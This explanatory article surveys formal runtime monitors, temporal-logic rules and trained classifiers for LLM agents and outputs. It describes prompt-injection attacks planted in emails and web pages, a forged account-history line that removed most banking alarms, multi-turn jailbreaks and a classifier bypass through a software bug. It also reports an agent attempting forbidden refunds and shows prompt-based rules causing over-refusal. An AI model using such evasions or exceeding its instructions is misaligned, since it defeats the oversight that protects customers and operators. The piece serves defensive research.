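When a policy forbids certain named actions, the monitor only has to look for those names in the trace. It doesn't have to predict whether the script about fifth powers will delete files. It lets the script search and stops it when it reaches the deletion command. It also lets the harmless script about cubes run forever.

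The advantage disappears if the agent emails the script to a colleague instead of running it. Sending the email is the last action the monitor can stop, so the monitor has to decide whether the script is harmful before it is sent. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can do this exactly if the set of forbidden texts is undecidable. The trace "write the text w, then send it" is forbidden exactly when w is forbidden, so an exact monitor would decide the undecidable set. If the colleague's computer has its own monitor, that monitor can still stop the deletion.

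An exact monitor must observe every action and be able to stop it. In practice, this means every effect must pass through a checkpoint, the system must check and carry out actions one at a time, and a refusal or a failed check must always block the action (Ferrando, 2026, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*).

Ordinary software can break each of these conditions. An agent may have a second route to the payment system that bypasses the checkpoint. Two refunds of £30 requested at the same moment can both pass a daily limit of £50. Simultaneous conversations can evade a monitor of a user's sessions in the same way. Some systems let an action through when the monitor takes too long to respond.

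### A rule about order

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. A shop might require "no order details before the customer is identified". Let "details" be true at any step where the agent calls the order tool, and "identified" at any step where the identification tool finds the customer. In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, the rule is

□(details → ⧫ identified).

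Here □ means "at every step", → means "if … then", and ⧫ means "at this step or an earlier one". Another symbol, ◇, means "at this step or a later one". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives, written as □(invoice → ◇ paid).

A program can translate the shop's formula into a finite automaton with three states: "unknown", "known" and "violated". The automaton starts in "unknown" and moves to "known" when the identification tool finds the customer. A call to the order tool would move it from "unknown" to "violated", so the monitor blocks that call.

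| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| search the catalogue | unknown | allow | unknown |
| get order details | unknown | block | unknown |
| find customer by email | unknown | allow, and a customer is found | known |
| get order details | known | allow | known |

After the blocked call, the automaton stays in "unknown" because the agent never received the order details. Ferrando warns that a monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation will refuse every later call, even after the customer has been identified. Resetting the monitor after each refusal isn't safe either, since it may erase an approval that still counts or the record that one was withdrawn.

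The invoice rule has no such monitor because it is a liveness property. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal rules both to block calls and to score finished runs, but checks liveness rules only when scoring.

The three-state automaton also has a serious gap. Once any customer has identified herself, it lets the agent look up anybody's orders. The rule has to connect the two calls:

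□ ∀o (details(o) → ⧫ identified(owner(o))).

The symbol ∀o means "for every order o". A shop can have any number of customers, so no fixed number of states is enough to enforce the rule. But a program can enforce it by keeping a list of the customers identified so far.

### Getting the agent to choose a permitted call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules like this one. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as Before, After and Forall. The shop's rule uses Before to let the agent call the order tool only if an earlier search by email found a customer and that customer owns the order. To check this, Agent-C takes the search result from the trace and looks up the order's owner in the shop's database.

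When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It checks that the call has all its arguments and that each has the right type.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks a solver whether the trace can still be continued in a way that follows every rule.
4. If the answer is yes, it executes the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another.
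5. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C executes nothing and records an error message that the model can read at its next step.

The solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy every condition in a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. If it gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call, so a slow check cannot let a violation through.

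In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave her order number. With DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying her. Agent-C rejected the same lookup, and the agent identified her first.

With an open model, Agent-C controls the choice of tokens, as constrained decoding does, and can go back to the start of a faulty call. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. In tests on the small open model Qwen3-8B, going back used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt.

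Kamath and colleagues prove that no call Agent-C releases breaks the rules, and that every run that ends without an error has followed all of them. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and the agent stops with one still open, Agent-C can report the missing call as an error but cannot make the model produce it.

### What perfect conformance guarantees

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They used 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's rate from 83.7% to 100%. The table shows the results for the ordinary tasks, first without Agent-C and then with it.

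| Model and setting | Followed the rules (%) | Completed the task within the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

Agent-C made a larger difference on the forbidden requests. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 5 of 17 shop tasks and 2 of 17 airline tasks. In one case it tried to send a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, which its instructions ruled out. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any forbidden requests.

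The 100% figures are expected from the proof, since Agent-C enforced the same rules that the test checked. The completion figures are more informative because a monitor could reach 100% by blocking everything. Completion rose because an agent whose call was rejected could often find a permitted way to finish. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task to 480 seconds, from 333 without any guardrail.

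Agent-C guarantees that the agent's actions follow the rules as written. The identification rule accepts anyone who gives Sofia Li's email address, so a stranger who knows the address can still get her order details. The refund rule allows the original payment method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". The policy requires the card to be in the customer's account already, but matching the name doesn't establish that, so some other part of the system has to check it.

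Rules that require the customer's consent depend even more on the model. Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only function is to record the customer's approval in the trace. Agent-C can check that the agent called this tool before changing an order, but the model judges whether a reply such as "I suppose so" meant approval when it decides to call the tool. Ferrando points out more generally that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did.

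An agent can also break a written rule without harming anyone. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which compiles temporal rules into automata, and uses it to check recorded customer service runs. Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the type of business, but there was no task on which all four attempts succeeded without breaking a rule. The rule it broke most often, in at least 97% of its successful runs, forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A business may have good reasons for that rule, but it has little to do with harm.

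### Rules in a monitor and rules in a prompt

A company could tell the model its rules or ask a second model to judge each call. Xiao and colleagues compared both methods with ContrAgent in seven kinds of customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted requests completed (%) | Forbidden requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91 | 32 |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
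| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

Putting the rules in the prompt and using the second model both made the system refuse too many permitted requests, and the problem grew with the number of rules. When ten or more rules applied, an agent with the rules in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted requests, while an agent with ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model as the agent, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdicts don't depend on which model proposes the call.

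How the monitor responds to a violation also affects the results. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures of up to 50 tool calls. In one setting, the monitor blocked a faulty call and explained why, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. In another, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four models, worse even than having no monitor, because the agents had no chance to recover. A company that needs a guarantee can't let repeated calls through, but it can still explain the violation and let the run continue.

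### Five general rules on recorded attacks

The rules in these tests came from detailed policies for particular businesses. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far general rules would go. They wrote five, each of which requires an approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The first is

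□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)).

They applied the rules to recordings that other researchers had published, instead of running any agents themselves. To do this they used MonPoly, an existing program that checks records against temporal formulas. One collection, AgentDojo, contains runs in which attackers planted instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agent read. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks that combine ordinary-looking calls into a harmful sequence.

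The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, an older model. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs. There were only 123 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. An alarm in those tasks is weak evidence of an attack, because moving money is the agent's normal job.

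Kekatos and colleagues attribute these results to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The rule "Moving money requires an approval" therefore flags every movement of money, and a list of keywords could do the same. Errors in the monitoring software do not explain the results, since three other monitors, including one with a computer-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks as MonPoly.

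Approvals are common in other recordings. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from the customer service tests that Kamath and colleagues based their own tests on. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But these runs contain no attacks, so we can't tell from them how many attacks the rules would catch.

The programs that prepare a recording for the monitor also make mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by looking for words in their names. At first they counted "ack" as a sign of approval, but it also matched unrelated tool names in the tests on the messaging program Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something.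 The rule raises no alarm because the tool's name counts as an approval.

### What the record has to contain

Kekatos and colleagues divide policies into four classes by what a monitor needs to know. The examples in the table illustrate the classes.

| Class | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | No transfer above £1,000 | the current call |
| Relational | Pay only people already in the account's history | names and values from earlier steps |
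| Metric | Export data only within 24 hours of consent | reliable times |
| Content-semantic | Send no threatening emails | the meaning of the text |

The attack recordings have no real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test metric policies only on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how often the rule would stop a real attack.

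The banking recordings allowed a test of relational policies. On its own, the general rule about money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs. A narrower version flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a payer or payee in earlier account data. It flagged only 24% of harmless runs and still caught 70% of successful attacks. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the body of an email, while a regular supplier's also appears in past transactions.

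This rule is only as reliable as the account history it reads, and an attacker can tamper with that history. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged recording, formatted to make the attacker's account look like an entry in the account data. This removed the alarm in 94% of the flagged banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases.

Both repaired rules accept a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. The planted line answers no lookup, so the monitor ignores it. After the repair, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The repair fails if an attacker can alter the database itself or forge a matching lookup.

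The original and repaired rules gave the same verdicts on every run without planted lines, so a test without an attacker cannot reveal how they differ. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future recordings contain twelve fields for every step, including the time, the source of each piece of information and an identifier that links each approval to an action. They add that the fields will stay empty if the test never gives a user a chance to approve anything.

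### Attacks outside the rules

*Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) derives eight monitoring rules from attacks on GPT-4o mini and tests them on eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on one DeepSeek model but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also proves that n rules can catch no more attacks than the n most common attack patterns account for, which follows directly from its assumption that each rule covers one pattern. But a rule that requires approval for every transfer covers any attack that ends in an unapproved transfer, whatever steps lead up to it. The limit therefore applies to narrow rules, not to temporal rules in general.

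Other attacks get through because they involve no forbidden action. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo attacks on 22 models, with rules that block actions aimed at a recipient or other target that came from untrusted text. The share of successful attacks fell from 18% to 5.3%. The rules used the benchmark's description of each task to decide which targets were legitimate, and a company would have to supply that information itself. In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious tool call. The planted text had, for example, changed what the agent wrote to the user or distracted it from its task.

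A collection called R-Judge contains many such cases, including leaked private information and unsafe advice. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. But Xiao and colleagues derived ContrAgent's rules from R-Judge's list of risks, so the result may not carry over to unlisted risks.

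### Labelling messages and then checking their order

Temporal rules can also cover conversation if a program first turns each message into labels. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that must warmly greet the customer and state its identification number before discussing anything else. In their system, TRAC, a language model reads the conversation and assigns labels such as "greeted warmly" or "gave number". A formal monitor then checks the order of the labels, just as it checks the order of tool calls.

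Alamdari and colleagues found that language models judge rules about the order of events less accurately as the relevant events move further apart and as the number of rules and labels grows. A formal monitor does not have this problem. When small models only assigned labels and a monitor checked the rules, the combination matched or beat much larger models that judged whole conversations without a monitor.

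Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, apply the idea to users who lead a chatbot towards harmful help over several messages. Their system describes each exchange with 15 possible labels, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the chatbot has given detailed steps, and whether it has effectively refused. Fixed procedures assign the labels, with no trained detector. Finite automata then check ten rules, four about a single exchange and six about two in a row. A rule of the second kind might have the form

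◇(aim ∧ ○ steps),

where ∧ means "and" and ○ means "at the next exchange". It describes a forbidden pattern, in which the user states a harmful aim and the chatbot gives detailed steps in the next exchange. SpecGuard holds back each reply until the automata have checked it. All ten rules require the chatbot to have provided something of substance, so a harmful request alone never raises an alarm.

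The automata apply the rules exactly, but whether they detect harm depends on the labels, which Li and colleagues describe as difficult to choose. If a label amounts to "this reply is harmful", the judgement is made when the label is assigned, and the automaton only repeats it. If labels record surface features, such as particular words, a paraphrase changes the labels. SpecGuard's labels lie between these extremes, but some still require a good deal of interpretation. For example, one records whether a harmful aim from earlier in the conversation is still active. This lets a rule about two exchanges reflect something the user said much earlier, but the labelling procedure has to determine whether a later question about solvents still serves that aim.

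Labelling errors can also accumulate over a conversation. If a labeller is right about 99% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many errors will not affect any rule, but a single important one can change the automaton's state and so affect later decisions. If the labeller wrongly decides that a customer has proved who she is, the automaton moves to "known" and allows every later request for order details. The shop's tool-call monitor avoids this error because it relies on the result of a database search.

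When such a system raises an alarm, a person can see which rule, messages and labels led to it, and check whether the labels were right. Engineers can also test the automaton and the labeller separately. They can prove that the automaton matches its formula, but they have to measure the labeller's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's judgements of the same examples.

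## Can the set of harmful outputs be learned from examples?

A program can learn from examples to recognise most harmful outputs of a given kind, but the examples cannot prove that it has learned the right set. Providers rely on such programs because they can often collect examples of a harm they cannot define. Since the 1960s, theorists have studied which languages a learner can work out from examples, and in 2026 some applied this theory to safety.

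### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner also has. The adversary presents the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if every guess after some point is right. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses, so it may never know that it has succeeded.

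For some lists of languages, no learner can always identify the right one from examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves this with integers in place of strings, and a simpler version of the proof follows. The list contains the language "all integers from a upwards" for every integer a, and also the language "all integers". The adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". If the learner never does, the adversary continues for ever, and the learner never gives the right answer. Once the learner makes that guess, the adversary presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then presents −2, and so on. If this never ends, the adversary presents every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has guessed a different language infinitely often.

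Gold proved that learners also fail on the list of all regular languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed which lists allow identification. Each language on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any smaller language on the list that lies inside it. Suppose the list consists of "all integers" and, for every integer n, "from n upwards". The language "from 5 upwards" has the tell-tale {5}. "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member a, and "from a upwards" contains the whole set. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) restates this condition for any list whose languages can be numbered.

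Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that, after each example, the learner only has to produce a new string from the language. It succeeds if all its strings after some point are correct. In the game with integers, the learner can easily do this by always answering with a number larger than any it has seen, without finding out where the language begins.

They proved that generation in this sense is possible for every numbered list of infinite languages. At step t, the learner does the following:

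1. It takes the first t languages on the list and drops any that lack a string the adversary has presented.
2. From the rest, it keeps each language that lies inside every remaining language before it on the list.
3. It outputs a new string from the last language it kept.

Suppose the true language is K. Any language earlier in the list that does not contain all of K lacks some string of K, so the learner drops it when that string appears. Every remaining language before K then contains K, so the learner keeps K. Any language it keeps after K lies inside K, so the output is correct whether the last language it keeps is K or a later one. The full algorithm compares finite parts of the languages, because no program can check every string of an infinite language.

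The learner may give up variety and draw its strings from an ever narrower part of K. For example, a chatbot could satisfy the definition by repeating one sentence with an extra "very" each time.

### Adding a harmful language

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second language to the game. The adversary picks a target language K and a harmful language H, each from its own list, and presents strings from both, each labelled with the language it comes from. A string that belongs to both eventually appears with both labels. The safe strings are those in K but not in H.

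They first prove that a learner cannot always identify the safe set. In their game, K is the set of all integers. H contains 0 and the positive even numbers, together with the negative numbers from −1 down to some limit, which may be none of them or all of them. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. It presents integers as members of K, and 0 and the positive even numbers as harmful, until the learner guesses that the safe set is the positive odd numbers and all the negative numbers. If the learner never guesses this, the adversary leaves H as it is, which makes that set the right answer.
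2. After the guess, it labels −1 harmful and continues until the learner guesses the positive odd numbers and the negative numbers from −2 down.
3. It then labels −2 harmful, and so on.

If this never ends, all the negative numbers are harmful and only the positive odd numbers are safe. The learner has then guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Harmful examples are of limited help because the label for K does not mean that a string is safe. The adversary can later label the same string harmful, so the learner never receives a confirmed safe example.

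If each string instead arrives with a correct label, "safe" or "harmful", a learner can eventually identify the safe set from any numbered list of candidate languages that includes it. The learner guesses the first language on the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong language before the right one disagrees with some label, so the learner eventually drops it. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that detecting invalid outputs is as hard as identifying the language when a detector has only valid examples, but is always possible in the limit when it also has labelled invalid ones. Providers therefore have a good reason to train their filters on both safe and harmful examples.

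### When is safe generation possible?

A learner can generate safely in the game above even though it cannot identify the safe set, because the positive odd numbers are never harmful. But Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation in general is at least as hard as identification in Gold's game. Gold's learner fails because it cannot tell the true language from a larger one that contains it. A program that always generated safely would let the learner test whether one candidate, M, lies inside another, N. The learner would run the program with M as the target and N as the harmful language, then check whether the output was in M but not in N, which is impossible if M lies inside N. The learner could then put smaller candidates before the larger ones that contain them, and guess the first that fits the examples.

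The proof assumes that all these comparisons are correct from some point on. There may be no such point with infinitely many candidates, because each comparison can take longer to settle than the last. The argument works for a finite list, but identification is already possible there. A separate theorem in the same paper avoids this problem by constructing an adversary directly.

A small game shows how such an adversary works. K is the set of all positive integers, and H contains either all of them or every even number plus the odd numbers up to some limit. If nothing is safe, the learner must eventually stop offering numbers and report that. The adversary begins as if only the even numbers were harmful, so the learner must eventually offer an odd number. If it first offers 7, for example, the adversary labels 1, 3, 5 and 7 harmful and continues as if 9 and all later odd numbers were safe.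 The adversary repeats this each time the learner offers an odd number that still looks safe. If the learner ever stops offering such numbers, it fails, because infinitely many safe numbers remain. If it never stops, every number turns out to be harmful, and the learner should have reported that nothing was safe.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify cases in which safe generation is possible:

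- **K and H share only finitely many strings.** The adversary eventually labels all of these harmful. Every new string from K is safe from then on, so the ordinary generation method works.
- **Every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H.** The learner generates from the smallest remaining candidate for K and avoids the largest remaining candidate for H.
- **Both languages are identifiable, and the learner can find out whether one language lies inside another.** It identifies both and then looks for strings in the difference.

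Without the guarantee in the second case, the same caution can make the learner wrongly report that nothing is safe, because the smallest candidate for K may lie inside the largest candidate for H.

### What infinite games imply for real models

These theorems do not show that real safety filters must fail, because a length limit leaves only finitely many possible policies, and identification in the limit is always possible on a finite list. But it may take an impractical number of examples, and no number fixed in advance is always enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a list of two languages, all strings and the strings of even length. After a million strings of even length, the next could still have odd length. Generation is easier, since on a finite list a fixed number of examples is enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends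 this result to generation with prompts and with feedback.

Learning is also easier if a small automaton can check the policy. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) studies languages that an automaton with at most s states can recognise. A learner can identify such a language exactly if the learner's memory can grow exponentially with s. With far less memory, it can still learn a set that contains no wrong strings and misses only strings shorter than 2s − 1 symbols. For the four-state rule against "attack at dawn", learning the permitted outputs this way would eventually give a guard that allows no forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks only some permitted outputs of fewer than seven tokens. However, the learner must know an upper limit on the number of states beforehand, and nobody knows one for "dangerous chemistry advice".

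The positive theorems also guarantee little about a learner's output at any particular time. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers languages that contain all but a finite set of strings. A learner can generate from these in the limit, but its first million answers may all be among the unknown exceptions. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that even simple classes of languages can require more examples than any computable bound.

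They draw the practical lesson that an overly broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable. But their example of an easy policy bans every string that contains the word "bomb", which covers infinitely many strings, so breadth is less of a problem if the policy is fully specified. The adversaries in their proofs win because the learner can never determine how much more will turn out to be harmful.

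### A trained classifier is a formal language

Providers mostly use classifiers, which compute a score for a text and block it if the score crosses a threshold. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine the score. Once the provider fixes the weights, the threshold, the numerical precision and the order of the calculations, a given text always gets the same verdict. The blocked texts then form a formal language, and running the classifier determines whether a text belongs to it. If the classifier can only read texts up to some length, the language is finite and therefore regular. If the classifier also reads the prompt, the same reasoning applies to the set of prompt-output pairs it blocks.

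Every such classifier is therefore an exact guard for the language it defines, but the provider has neither a readable description of that language nor a proof that it matches the policy. An engineer can read the rule against "attack at dawn" off its four-state automaton, but has to test a classifier one text at a time. Retraining also changes the language, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

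Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a human-readable list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each topic, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The classifiers learn from these examples, and their trained weights, rather than the constitution itself, determine what the system blocks.

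After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers share a harmless opening but only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues developed the later version of the system. In training, they give most weight to the tokens at which the classifier is most confident of harm, and average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not count as evidence of harm.

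### How well the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

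An improved version, tested on the topic of chemical weapons, was much more practical. The protected model blocked about 95% of 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

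The tests also revealed weaknesses outside the classifiers. A program scored the answers by looking for expected details, and some testers earned points with very long answers that contained little useful help. One apparently complete success was due to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered. A provider therefore also has to test the software around a classifier.

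Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. The one that uses the least computation begins with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity at each token. The model already produces this activity when it runs, so for a medium-sized open model a probe would need about 20,000 times less computation than even a small separate classifier. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

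| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security could again be due to chance. If serious weaknesses turned up at the same rate as in the first design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the paid programme did find attacks on the third design that worked for all the questions, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the last design refuses at most one request in 2,000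 by mistake. Mistaken refusals are probably more common for researchers in biology or chemistry, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

A high success rate against one attack can also be misleading. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover other methods, such as the automated attacks that got past Anthropic's filter in more than nine cases out of ten.

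### Self-assessment, long texts and gaps in coverage

Some newer systems look for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation immediately after its own reply. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

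The stronger classifier served as the standard, so the 78% measures agreement between two AI systems. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce about 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. This many false flags may be acceptable for choosing what people should review, but not for blocking users automatically.

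Classifiers can also fail on texts that are longer than their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes for detecting cyberattacks performed poorly on long inputs. New designs helped, but the probes also needed more varied training data. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts that put many harmful example conversations before the real request. One classifier imitated the examples and gave no valid verdict in 88.1% of cases. A filter has to flag any text that gets no valid verdict, or an attacker can get past it by confusing the classifier.

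A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon classifiers for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors. Measurements on traffic the classifiers did cover don't show how safe those exchanges were.

### What statistical guarantees cover

A provider that cannot prove its classifier correct can still limit how often it makes certain mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues, whose monitor raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold, choose the threshold with a simple rule. Suppose they have n acceptable outputs, and k of these would trigger an alarm at a given threshold. To keep the false alarm rate at or below ε, they choose the highest threshold for which

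(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 acceptable outputs and a 1% limit on false alarms, the rule lets at most nine of those outputs trigger an alarm. A new acceptable output can then trigger an alarm only if its lowest score is among the ten lowest of the 1,000. If the new output comes from the same source as the others, the chance of this is at most 1%. With fewer than 99 acceptable outputs, the rule cannot guarantee a 1% limit.

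This guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples that the provider might have collected. A stricter rule limits the false alarm rate for all but a small, preset share of those sets, but usually misses more harmful outputs. Either way, a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee. The provider can instead use harmful examples to limit missed detections, but then has to accept the resulting false alarm rate. Both guarantees require future outputs to resemble the labelled ones, and attackers look for outputs that do not.

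*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies how likely a model is to produce a harmful output for one fixed prompt. The ordinary method is to run the model many times and count the harmful outputs. If 1,000 runs produce none, the true probability is below about 0.37% with 95% confidence, but it could be zero or one in a million.

Their method finds a lower limit on the probability of a harmful output by searching through possible outputs. It uses the model's internal activity to guess which beginnings are likely to become harmful, and extends those token by token. When a beginning is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. No output is counted twice, so the total cannot exceed the true probability, even if the guesses are poor.

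In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, the search used a budget of 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful output was at least about 6 in 10 million. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful outputs and gave an upper limit of about 5% on that probability. The lower limit can prove that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but a lower limit of zero would not prove that it is safe.

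The search also needs a judge that labels each beginning as harmful or harmless, and no later text may undo a harmful label. In three of the tests, the judge was a list of three words or phrases. One list, for a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, included Scapy, a general tool for working with network data. An answer that named Scapy counted as harmful even if it gave no instructions for breaking in.

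Nazeri and colleagues instead allow a trained classifier or a human moderator to be the judge, and Schirmer and colleagues also need someone to label their examples. The mathematical limits on error are then relative to those labels. If the judge mistakes a disguised recipe for a poem, letting it through counts as correct in the monitor's measured error rate, and the search leaves it out of the total.
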